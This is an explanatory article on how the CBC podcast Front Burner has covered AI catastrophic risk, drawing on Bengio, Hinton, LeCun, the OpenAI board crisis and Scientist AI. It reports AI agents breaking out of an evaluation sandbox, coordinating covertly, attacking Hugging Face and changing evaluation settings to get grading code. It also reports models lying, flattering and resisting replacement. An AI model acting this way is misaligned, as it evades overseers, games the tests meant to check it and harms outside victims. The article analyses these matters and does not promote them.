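# AI existential risk on Front Burner, the CBC podcast hosted by Jayme Poisson

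## The podcast, the two Canadian scientists and the warnings of spring 2023

*Front Burner* is a daily news podcast that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), Canada's public broadcaster, has run since 2018. Its regular host is Jayme Poisson, a former newspaper reporter. Most episodes are about politics, crime, the economy or war. Since 2023, a few have covered possible catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

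The central episode came out on 8 May 2023. The guest was Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind ChatGPT. A week earlier, the public had learned that Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's colleague for decades, had left Google and wanted to talk about the dangers of the same technology.

### The programme

CBC releases an episode every weekday morning. The median length is 24 minutes, and most episodes run between 22 and 28. Each episode usually covers one story with one guest, though a May 2023 episode on bail reform had both a parliamentary reporter and a defence lawyer. CBC promises conversations with "the smartest people covering the biggest stories", and the typical guest is a journalist who has been reporting on the subject, less often a scientist who helped create what is being discussed.

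Poisson came to the job from the *Toronto Star*, where she had won awards for an investigation of mercury poisoning in the Grassy Narrows First Nation. She had never worked in broadcasting. *Guiding us through the hot story of the day* (Allemang, 2018) describes a friendly format, about 20 minutes long and closer to a chat than a bulletin, which CBC designed for younger listeners who had given up on radio and television. Poisson said the job was to "be open-minded and just ask smart people their position on complicated issues", and she listed technology and power among the themes she wanted to return to. According to Allemang, in the early months she kept a print reporter's habit of stopping people mid-sentence to check the order of events, and her producer would shout "Stop doing that!" into her earpiece. She had only just started, so the anecdote shouldn't be given too much weight, but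 interviews about AI risk depend a lot on whether the interviewer stops the guest to ask what a word means or where a number comes from, and the format discourages that.

Poisson does not host every episode of CBC's *Front Burner*. Guest hosts in the show's listing for April to June 2023 include Alex Panetta, Saroja Coelho, Jodie Martinson and Matthew Amha. CBC named no host for the Bengio episode, so Poisson probably conducted the interview, but this is not confirmed.

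The listing consists of show notes, the short descriptions that CBC publishes with each episode. They identify the guest and the subject and list the questions CBC advertised, but they don't show what the guest answered or how hard the host pressed. CBC posts transcripts on its website, but this account does not use them. It is based on titles, show notes and what the guests wrote, signed or said elsewhere, so it contains no dialogue from the programme.

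### Hinton, Bengio and the "godfathers"

Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Both made their names in deep learning, which Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'* explains in simple terms. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units that influence one another through connections of different strengths, or "weights". A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network turns the pixels of a cat picture into the label "cat", without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat. "Deep" means that the network has many layers.

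Even the people who build a neural network have trouble predicting what it will do, which matters for the warnings that came later. Its behaviour depends on an enormous number of weights that no person chose, whereas a programmer can read an ordinary program line by line and see what it will do.

Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972. By the early 2000s he and Bengio, along with the French-born researcher Yann LeCun, were among a small group who still believed in the approach. LeCun had done postdoctoral work under Hinton and had worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. Then processors got faster, datasets grew much larger, and the method became dominant in the field. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for breakthroughs that "have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing," according to the citation in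 ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019).

The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, called them "fathers of the deep-learning revolution". In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), Hinton traced the nickname "godfather" to a research meeting more than a decade earlier. He had organised the meeting, was the senior person there and kept interrupting everybody, so a fellow researcher, Andrew Ng, started calling him the godfather. "It wasn't intended as complimentary, I don't think," Hinton said. The press later applied the nickname to all three prizewinners.

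The label is handy for a headline and establishes that Hinton and Bengio know how these systems work, but it does not make them experts on how societies respond to new technology. It can also give the impression that the three speak as one. CBC's notes for the May 2023 episode described only two of the trio, the Canadians, as raising the alarm.

### The pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent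 experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check that everyone followed them. Other AI research could continue.

More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed the open letter early on, and the count has since reached 31,810. Bengio signed on 29 March. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he told a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, but that "we have to start somewhere."

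The letter's questions about what society should allow cover quite different kinds of harm. Two of them are about propaganda and the loss of jobs, which are near-term harms, meaning damage that AI can do without surpassing humans. For example, Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that the Republican National Committee in the United States had published fake, AI-made images that April, showing China invading Taiwan and banks failing if Joe Biden were re-elected.

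Another question is whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, by Brown, describes an example Hinton gave at a conference in early May. In it, people give a system a goal and the ability to set its own subgoals. Having more control helps with nearly any goal, so the system adopts "get more control" as a subgoal. If it is much smarter than the people around it, it can get that control by manipulating them, without having to operate any machinery itself. Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, is enough to cause this even without malice.

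The weakest step in the argument is from "control would be useful" to "the system will go after it". Hinton said that some versions of the technology, including ChatGPT, could already create subgoals. He introduced the rest of the argument as "my big worry", and at that time no experiment supported its claims about how capable systems would behave.

Existential risk is the most extreme form of loss of control. In *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, Goodyear quotes Hinton telling Nil Köksal, the host of another CBC programme, *As It Happens*, that an advanced intelligence might conceivably take over: "It would mean the end of people." Loss of control can also be far less severe. A bank that cannot shut down a runaway trading program has lost control of it, but humanity survives.

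### Hinton leaves Google

On Monday 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* ran an interview in which Hinton, then 75, explained why he was leaving Google. He had been there since 2013, when Google paid $44 million for a company he had founded with two of his students. Word spread quickly that a godfather of AI had quit to warn the world, which is roughly right but incomplete.

Hinton corrected part of it the same day. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied having left to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He also told the BBC, in an interview that the Saudi Gazette reprinted, that he had left because at 75 it was time to retire and because he wanted to say some good things about Google.

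He had already raised the risk in March, while still at the company, when he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeated the remark after he resigned.

The larger reason was that Hinton had changed his mind about computer models. He had long assumed that they were inferior to the brain, but he came to suspect that they might be a better form of intelligence. Part of his argument was that many copies of one model can run on different machines, each learning something different, and then share what they have learned almost at once, while people have to teach one another slowly, through talk. He also compared the models with the brain in size. Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, reports about 100 trillion connections in a human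 brain and between 500 billion and a trillion in the technology underlying ChatGPT. Yet Hinton said that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and he concluded that the machines might have the better learning algorithm.

An obvious objection is that these networks need far more data and energy than a person does to learn anything in the first place. Hinton replied that this is the wrong comparison because, once trained, a system like GPT-4 picks up new things quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new result faster than a schoolchild would. That is a fair answer about speed, but the original training still takes far more data and energy. Knowing many facts is also different from being able to act well in the world, and in those weeks Hinton inferred the second from the first rather readily.

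His timelines also varied, though his later estimates were all shorter than his original one. He told the *Times* that he used to think smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away or more. In March, he told CBS that he had cut his estimate for general-purpose AI from 20 to 50 years to 20 or less. By late May, in KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023), it was "maybe only five years", and in June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg that there was a 50-50 chance within 20 years. These are hunches, and he did not claim they were anything more. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he says in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

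Hinton's much-repeated line about regretting his life's work was mostly about people misusing AI systems that work as intended. He told the *Times* that it was hard to see how to prevent "bad actors from using it for bad things". He also talked about machines taking over, often in the same interview, and the coverage did not always distinguish the two worries.

Hinton thought that the laboratories should not scale up their systems "until they have understood whether they can control it", but he never signed the pause letter because he considered a pause impractical. "The research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here," he said in the KUNC report, and he told the conference audience that competition between companies also made a halt unlikely. He had no alternative plan at that stage. A year later he was arguing that companies should spend 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources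 on studying how AI might escape human control, and that governments would have to make them do it.

### From the Bengio episode to the extinction statement

CBC's listing of *Front Burner* episodes for 6 March to 11 April 2023 includes none about the pause letter. The episode on the day Bengio signed the letter was about the protests in Israel, and the next day's was about Pride Nights in the National Hockey League. Hinton's resignation seems to have prompted the show to cover AI, because CBC cited it in the notes for the 8 May episode, *AI 'godfather' on the tech's global threat*. Bengio was the guest. The episode runs 28 minutes and 38 seconds, a little longer than most, and CBC advertised it as covering both near-term dangers and what it would take for AI to threaten humanity. It is the only one of close to seventy regular episodes between early March and mid-June that CBC presented as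 about AI.

Three weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Leaders from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had not signed.

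The statement was deliberately short. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts shared the concern. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that this preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. The statement called for no pause, set no deadline and proposed no rules for laboratories, which helps to explain how Hinton, who had turned down the March letter, and the executives whose companies that letter would have restrained could all sign it. It is good evidence that many well-informed people took extinction seriously as a possibility, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was or what they would give up to prevent it.

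CBC's episode the next morning was about killer whales ramming boats off the coast of Spain. No episode up to the middle of June was advertised as being about the extinction statement, though a guest may well have mentioned it in passing, which would not appear in the show notes.

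## A scientist's testimony: the Yoshua Bengio interview of May 2023

CBC's notes for the Bengio episode of 8 May 2023 opened with experts' warnings about "the mortal threats of losing control" and mentioned economic and ethical risks alongside the existential one. They advertised two questions, what the near-term dangers are and what it would take for AI to threaten humanity. The second is more useful because answering it means naming conditions, and a listener can check whether each one holds, which is hard to do with a general warning. Bengio wrote and spoke about both questions at length that spring and summer, and the answers below come from his essays and from interviews with other outlets, not from *Front Burner*.

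### The near-term dangers

Bengio's most immediate worry in 2023 was politics. He told David Remnick of The New Yorker Radio Hour that there was a "non-negligible risk" of the technology disrupting democracies in the short term. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from the middle of that year, explains how. A language model can talk with people one at a time, build something like intimacy, and use it to change what they believe or get them to do things. It can do this without a robot body, and some people are very suggestible. He wanted governments to punish the counterfeiting of human identities as severely as the counterfeiting of money, to require labels on machine-made content, and to make people register in person for internet accounts, a step that would greatly reduce ordinary users' anonymity.

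He also worried about weapons. In the Remnick interview he recalled the Russian officer who refused to launch on what turned out to be a false alarm, because he thought it was wrong. A machine in the same position might follow its instructions. He expected people who already had power to use AI to get more unless governments stepped in, for example through taxes.

Some critics thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems. Bengio, who had campaigned on those harms for years, called this a very important point but rejected the idea that people had to choose between the two concerns. He wrote that people don't ignore future sea-level rise just because climate change is already causing droughts. This reasoning suits a government, which can regulate both, better than a 28-minute programme. Each minute on extinction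 leaves less time for everything else, so CBC's decision to advertise both subjects looks sensible.

### How a rogue AI could arise

Two weeks after the episode, Bengio posted *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), his fullest answer to the second question. It contains numbered definitions, hypotheses and claims. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He said that no such system existed yet.

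Bengio starts from two premises. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. Anyone who rejects this has to believe that intelligence either requires something supernatural or depends on the particular material it runs on. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people. One reason is that copies of it could pool what they learn, an argument Hinton was also making. Bengio adds that a brain runs on about 12 watts while a cluster of 10,000 AI chips uses on the order of a million, so engineers can try designs that need too much energy to have evolved.

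Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, using reinforcement learning, in which rewards make successful behaviour more likely. Together with the two premises, this means somebody could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own. Such a system is potentially rogue if its goals do not firmly include human well-being. In Bengio's example, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills most of humanity because humans are the main obstacle and nobody had specified clearly enough what counts as harm.

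All of these claims are about what could happen, and Bengio himself raises the objection that harm is possible rather than certain. He replies that nobody yet knows how to align such a system reliably, and that a small misalignment that would be harmless in a weak program could be fatal in one much more powerful than the people around it.

An AI's goals could come to conflict with human interests in several ways. One is through subgoals such as gaining control, as in Hinton's example. Another is wireheading, named after experiments in which an animal could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of its own brain, and kept pressing until it starved. An AI that found a way to secure its reward directly might likewise drop its intended task and put everything into keeping the reward coming. Bengio also compares AI systems with corporations. Society wants useful goods from corporations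 but can only write down a cruder goal, roughly "maximise profit within the law", so they look for loopholes and lobby to change the law. The comparison is helpful because the harm doesn't depend on anyone being malicious or on the corporation being conscious. It is also more hopeful than he makes it sound, since antitrust and pollution laws have partly worked. He answers that a corporation still needs people to carry out its actions and an AI system might not.

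The simplest case is a person who creates a rogue AI on purpose. Few people want to destroy humanity, and those who do lack the means, but a public recipe for a rogue AI would provide them. A nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, but ChatGPT's users needed only a few months to find ways around its restrictions, and a program called Auto-GPT had already turned it into a system that set its own subgoals to pursue whatever goal a user typed. Other people might create a rogue AI without meaning to. Armies and companies give their systems more autonomy because it makes them more effective, and some researchers are attracted to building something human-like. There may also be no single culprit, because when thousands of people tinker with these systems and copy the versions that perform best, the copying favours autonomy.

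Bengio's remedies ranged from concrete to utopian. As "a good start", he proposed a ban on giving autonomy and agency to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, backed by treaties modelled on Cold War arms control. The industry later gave such systems autonomy and agency. He also proposed much less inequality, mental health care for the whole planet and an end to war, so that fewer people would want to do harm and armies would have no reason to exist. He rejected a worldwide surveillance state because he thought it would put its own power first.

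How likely did he think all this was? In the FAQ, Bengio gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, where he had previously thought 20 to 100. For the risk itself he offered a formula and invited readers to supply the numbers:

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A means that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B means someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic, and C means someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D means existing defences hold. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens.

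Someone who puts 50 per cent on everything gets a risk of about 19 per cent. Someone who puts 20 per cent on A, 10 per cent each on B and C, and 90 per cent on the defences gets about 0.4 per cent, nearly fifty times lower, and neither set of guesses is absurd. The bracket also treats B and C as independent. They probably aren't, since carelessness that allows one makes the other more likely, so the formula somewhat overstates the risk. The exercise is useful for showing people where they disagree.

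### LeCun, Mitchell and the Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 Bengio defended his view in a debate at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub, a Canadian outlet, published the interviews.

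LeCun said that AI safety was an engineering problem like any other. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he used to think exactly like this. But ChatGPT already had over 100 million users, so the technology was well past its earliest stage, and existing rules on biological agents work whatever the exact pathogen is. LeCun is right about detailed technical rules, which engineers can't write for a system that doesn't exist. Bengio is right about broader rules, because a government can require licences and audits before it knows the design.

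LeCun also thought that people would not build such a system if they couldn't make it safe. He pointed to nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers planned in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous. Bengio's counterexample was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Abandoning a technology is much easier when no rival will continue developing it, and AI developers plainly have rivals who would.

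Bengio and LeCun's deepest disagreement was about the desire to dominate. LeCun argued that humans have it because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, like chimpanzees and baboons. Orangutans are also clever but have no wish to dominate anybody, he argued, so engineers can build intelligent machines without that desire. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence brings ambition with it, but Bengio's argument was that almost any goal makes survival and control useful: "If you want to achieve anything, you need to survive 'til then." A system with no desire to dominate would still have a reason to resist if it worked out that someone was about to switch it off before it finished its task.

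LeCun told Griffiths that he had a safer design in mind, though he hadn't built it and didn't know if it worked. He also called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. In April 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, still described predicting the next word as the first stage of training for today's large language models. If LeCun loses the bet, his view that these systems are unsafe would support Bengio's side.

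LeCun was also confident that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people, because they are more numerous and better funded. Bengio accepted that AI could help with defence, provided that it was already safe. He worried most that one group would find an improvement that suddenly put its system far ahead of everyone else's. LeCun's argument is the stronger of the two if progress is gradual.

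Mitchell challenged the evidence. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of websites, and lied to the worker. She looked into it and found that a person had typed the prompts, suggested using a hired worker and done everything that needed the web. She said that GPT-4 had no agency or desires, that warnings of extinction were "great marketing" for AI companies, and that society's many layers of institutions would absorb a shock. Only the bad-actor scenario seemed plausible to her, and she did not consider it an existential threat.

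Bengio agreed with part of this. He told Griffiths that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, so the two were fairly close on the state of the technology in 2023. He correctly expected the lack of agency to be temporary; within three years companies were selling agents. On resilience, he wrote that society built its defences against humans and that nobody knows how well they would hold against something smarter. This is hard to settle in advance because a society can look resilient before a shock it can't absorb.

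Not all of the motion's supporters were happy with the evening. The forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* assumes the pair were less convincing than its author had hoped, and looks for lessons.

### What an expert's word is worth

Bengio can testify first-hand that progress surprised people who build neural networks. He told Remnick that most researchers had expected something at the level of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to take perhaps another 10 or 20 years. But LeCun, who shared the same prize, told Griffiths that the advances were not particularly surprising to researchers. Since two of the three laureates disagree about whether their own field was surprised, their credentials are not enough to settle how dangerous its future products will be.

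In the FAQ, Bengio notes that he is not an ethics expert and that answering his four-part poll takes expertise well beyond AI. Still, his testimony carries some weight because it went against his own life's work. In an open letter published by *Transformer* in October 2026, he admitted that for a long time he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved. This is a plausible reason for experts to underrate a risk. But incentives can also lead experts to overrate one, and the same letter asks researchers to leave the leading AI companies and praises the institute that Bengio now runs. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who shares many of Bengio's concerns, told him that explaining away people's views by their motives persuades nobody, whichever side does it. Bengio agreed that it was better to answer the arguments one by one.

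### Lying and cheating agents

By 2026 the evidence went beyond thought experiments. On 11 September, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Bengio published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. His explanation begins with training. A model first learns to imitate writing by people who have goals, and the patterns it picks up reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools and producing answers that human raters like.

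Raters often prefer answers that tell them what they want to hear, so the model learns to flatter. Staying in operation helps with almost any task, so a model may act to avoid replacement even though nobody gave it that goal. It can also imitate the many examples of self-preservation in human writing. Agents with overlapping goals do better if they communicate. Much of this repeats the argument of 2023, but Bengio now had real behaviour to explain. He predicted that this behaviour would become more severe as capabilities grew unless companies changed how they trained their most advanced models.

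He called these explanations hypotheses, and they should be treated as such. A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) had compared research on AI "scheming", i.e. covertly pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into their animals and had no strong theory. The paper warned AI researchers against doing the same. Bengio guards against reading human traits into AI by saying that "seek" is only shorthand, as when a plant seeks sunlight. The break-ins also had real victims, so they are stronger evidence than a striking laboratory transcript. But their cause is still unsettled. Imitation and goal-seeking could produce the same behaviour, and cleaner training text might help with imitation but would do little about goal-seeking.

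His tone had also sharpened. In an AFP interview from the same month, published in The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" of what could follow and asked for controls like those on nuclear arms.

### Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine was one with no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build such an AI. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying he was responding to evidence of "deception, cheating, lying, hacking, self-preservation" in the leading models. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany added C$300 million.

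The project is called Scientist AI, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. Scientist AI is supposed to learn what is probably true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write. Its developers would first label most of the training text as "this person claimed X" and label only things like measurements and mathematical proofs as plain facts. The system would then have to explain why people made their claims. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.

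The system answers a question with a probability. This would approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is how likely a statement is given some starting assumptions and all the data. Training never rewards the system for what happens after it answers, so training doesn't push it to skew its answers to influence events. As a guardrail, it would estimate how much an agent's planned action raises the odds of harm, and software around it would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold.

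The main safety result is a short inequality:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that random initial settings could give are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million.

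Those figures are only illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a catastrophe would take many coordinated errors. That sounds right, but networks that can translate French are also vanishingly rare among random networks, and training reliably produces them because it rewards translation. The result therefore depends almost entirely on C. They argue that C is small because training carries no signal about consequences and could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. The method for sorting the training data is so far a list of requirements.

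Bengio is still optimistic about it. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that he now considered a dictatorship built with AI probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he could see a way to avoid losing control. That judgment relies heavily on a system that nobody has built at scale.

Many critics doubt Scientist AI can compete. One commenter on the interview imagined two armies, one with a system that answers questions about where to aim and the other with a system that just starts shooting. Bengio responds that the predictor can itself become an agent if you ask it which action would probably achieve a goal safely, and that he can extend the mathematics to cover this. Wiblin asked why the big companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might even be more capable. Bengio said he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too absorbed in competing with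 one another to try a different approach.

Time is also a problem, because the leading companies are moving fast and a Scientist AI comparable in size to their models would cost billions. Bengio answered that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make Scientist AI arrive any sooner. LawZero could move faster by retraining existing models whose weights are public to behave more like Scientist AI, but those versions would lack the mathematical guarantees.

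## Journalists and analysts as guests: OpenAI, escaped AI agents and the question of hype

Bengio was an unusual guest because he had helped build the technology that worried him. Most of the people *Front Burner* has since invited to talk about AI are reporters. They don't have first-hand experience of training neural networks, but they can find out what a company did, compare it with what its executives said and ask who gains from a frightening story. Two of these episodes, both about OpenAI, come close to the subject of catastrophic risk.

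### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Wednesday, CBC published Front Burner's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), a 22-minute episode with Steven Levy, editor at large of *Wired*. The full title includes the question "did profit and safety collide?" In the episode notes, CBC asked why "a board tasked with keeping AI in check" had removed Altman, and who controls a technology that could change the world.

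Levy knew the company well, having published a long feature about it that September, *What OpenAI Really Wants*. He reported that OpenAI's documents provided for rethinking all its financial arrangements if it ever built human-level AI.

CBC's question made sense because of OpenAI's structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, most of which came from Microsoft. The non-profit's directors kept control of both, and their duty was to humanity, not to investors. They could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, without asking Microsoft, and did so. They said only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples.

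Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined the threat even though he had voted as a director to fire Altman. In the early hours of 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board. CBC still described Altman as "just fired" in its notes for that morning's episode, so part of the conversation may have been out of date by the time it was released.

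The directors had explained so little that other people supplied theories. Reuters reported that same day that researchers had written to the board about a discovery, known as Q*, that they thought could threaten humanity. A source told *The Verge* that the board never received such a letter. If the Reuters story had been right about the motive, the firing would have been an attempt to stop dangerous AI research, but what has come out since suggests a more ordinary motive.

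Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey gives an example in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

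The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Altman was already back in charge, so the finding deserves some caution. But it doesn't flatly contradict Toner, who never claimed that the directors had seen a dangerous model. She complained that they couldn't oversee safety if they couldn't rely on what the chief executive told them. So profit and safety did conflict, but less directly than the episode's title suggests.

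CBC's other question, about who controls AI, has a clearer answer. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not keep him out for a week. Employees could leave, Microsoft was ready to hire them, and a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. A board that tried to halt a dangerous project could fail in the same way if the staff did not go along with it.

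*Front Burner* returned to OpenAI in August 2025 with the journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*. According to the episode notes, Altman compared the project to the Manhattan Project when he first pitched it to Musk. Using that comparison to raise money suggests that the danger was part of the appeal.

### The break-in of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 CBC released *What happens when AI breaks containment?*, with Will Douglas Heaven, senior AI editor at *MIT Technology Review*. "Containment" means keeping an AI system in a closed environment during testing. CBC asked whether two developments marked a point of no return or were hype: Altman's talk of a "singularity" and a break-in by OpenAI's own agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision).

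In July, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

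Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later account of a related case. On 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

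Neither of the answers CBC offered fits the incident very well. After a point of no return, people can't recover control, but here outside investigators reconstructed what had happened within weeks. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so it isn't surprising that they hacked, but it should worry people that they attacked a real company outside the test and that hundreds of them did it together.

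"Hype" fits even less. AI companies do gain when people think their products are powerful, as Melanie Mitchell had said of extinction warnings in 2023. But Hugging Face was a real victim, METR is not part of OpenAI, and OpenAI is unlikely to want a lawsuit from the largest American state for the publicity. The incident was a small-scale loss of control. It also bears on Bengio's argument that systems will pursue useful subgoals nobody gave them, since finding out how a test is scored helps with almost any test. It doesn't show that such systems would take the much bigger step of seeking power over people.

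A break-in by AI agents can't confirm Altman's claim about the singularity, because his claim is about the pace of AI progress. Agents could escape a badly built test environment even if progress stopped tomorrow. "Singularity" usually means a point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early, "larval" form of self-improvement. He expected the change to feel manageable to the people living through it.

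### Heaven and the word "hype"

Heaven had been on the programme a few months earlier. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company HyperWrite, published a 5,000-word post on X titled "Something big is happening", which went viral. In it he said that AI now did his job better than he did. The head of Anthropic had also written that AI could replace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Front Burner asked whether the world was on the edge of something big or this was "another way to build hype amid fears of a bubble", and brought in Heaven "to separate reality from hype".

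He was a sensible choice. He had heard the case for alarm from its best-known advocate, Hinton, whom he interviewed at home in London in spring 2023, days before Hinton's departure from Google became public. He has also criticised the alarm in later articles for *MIT Technology Review*, including *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023) and *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a machine that matches people at every kind of task. In the second article he compares belief in its arrival to a conspiracy theory, partly because believers can always move the date when a prediction fails.

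That criticism works well against predictions such as Shumer's post, in which a man who sells AI tools described his own experience. It is much weaker against the July break-in, because people can accept METR's account of what the agents did without believing in AGI. CBC asked the same guest nearly the same question twice in one year, but the evidence was much stronger the second time.

### Doubts about extinction, doubts about money and present harms

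In discussions of AI, "hype" can mean that the technology is weak, that the danger is exaggerated or that the shares are overpriced. *Front Burner* has had guests who help to distinguish these claims.

Paul Kedrosky, who invests in young companies as a partner at SK Ventures and is a research fellow at MIT, discussed the money behind the AI boom. His episode, *If AI is a bubble, what happens when it pops?*, seems to date from mid-November 2025. CBC wrote in its notes, "This recent round of bubble fear isn't about the tech itself." The worry was that companies were financing the boom in ways that resembled earlier, devastating bubbles.

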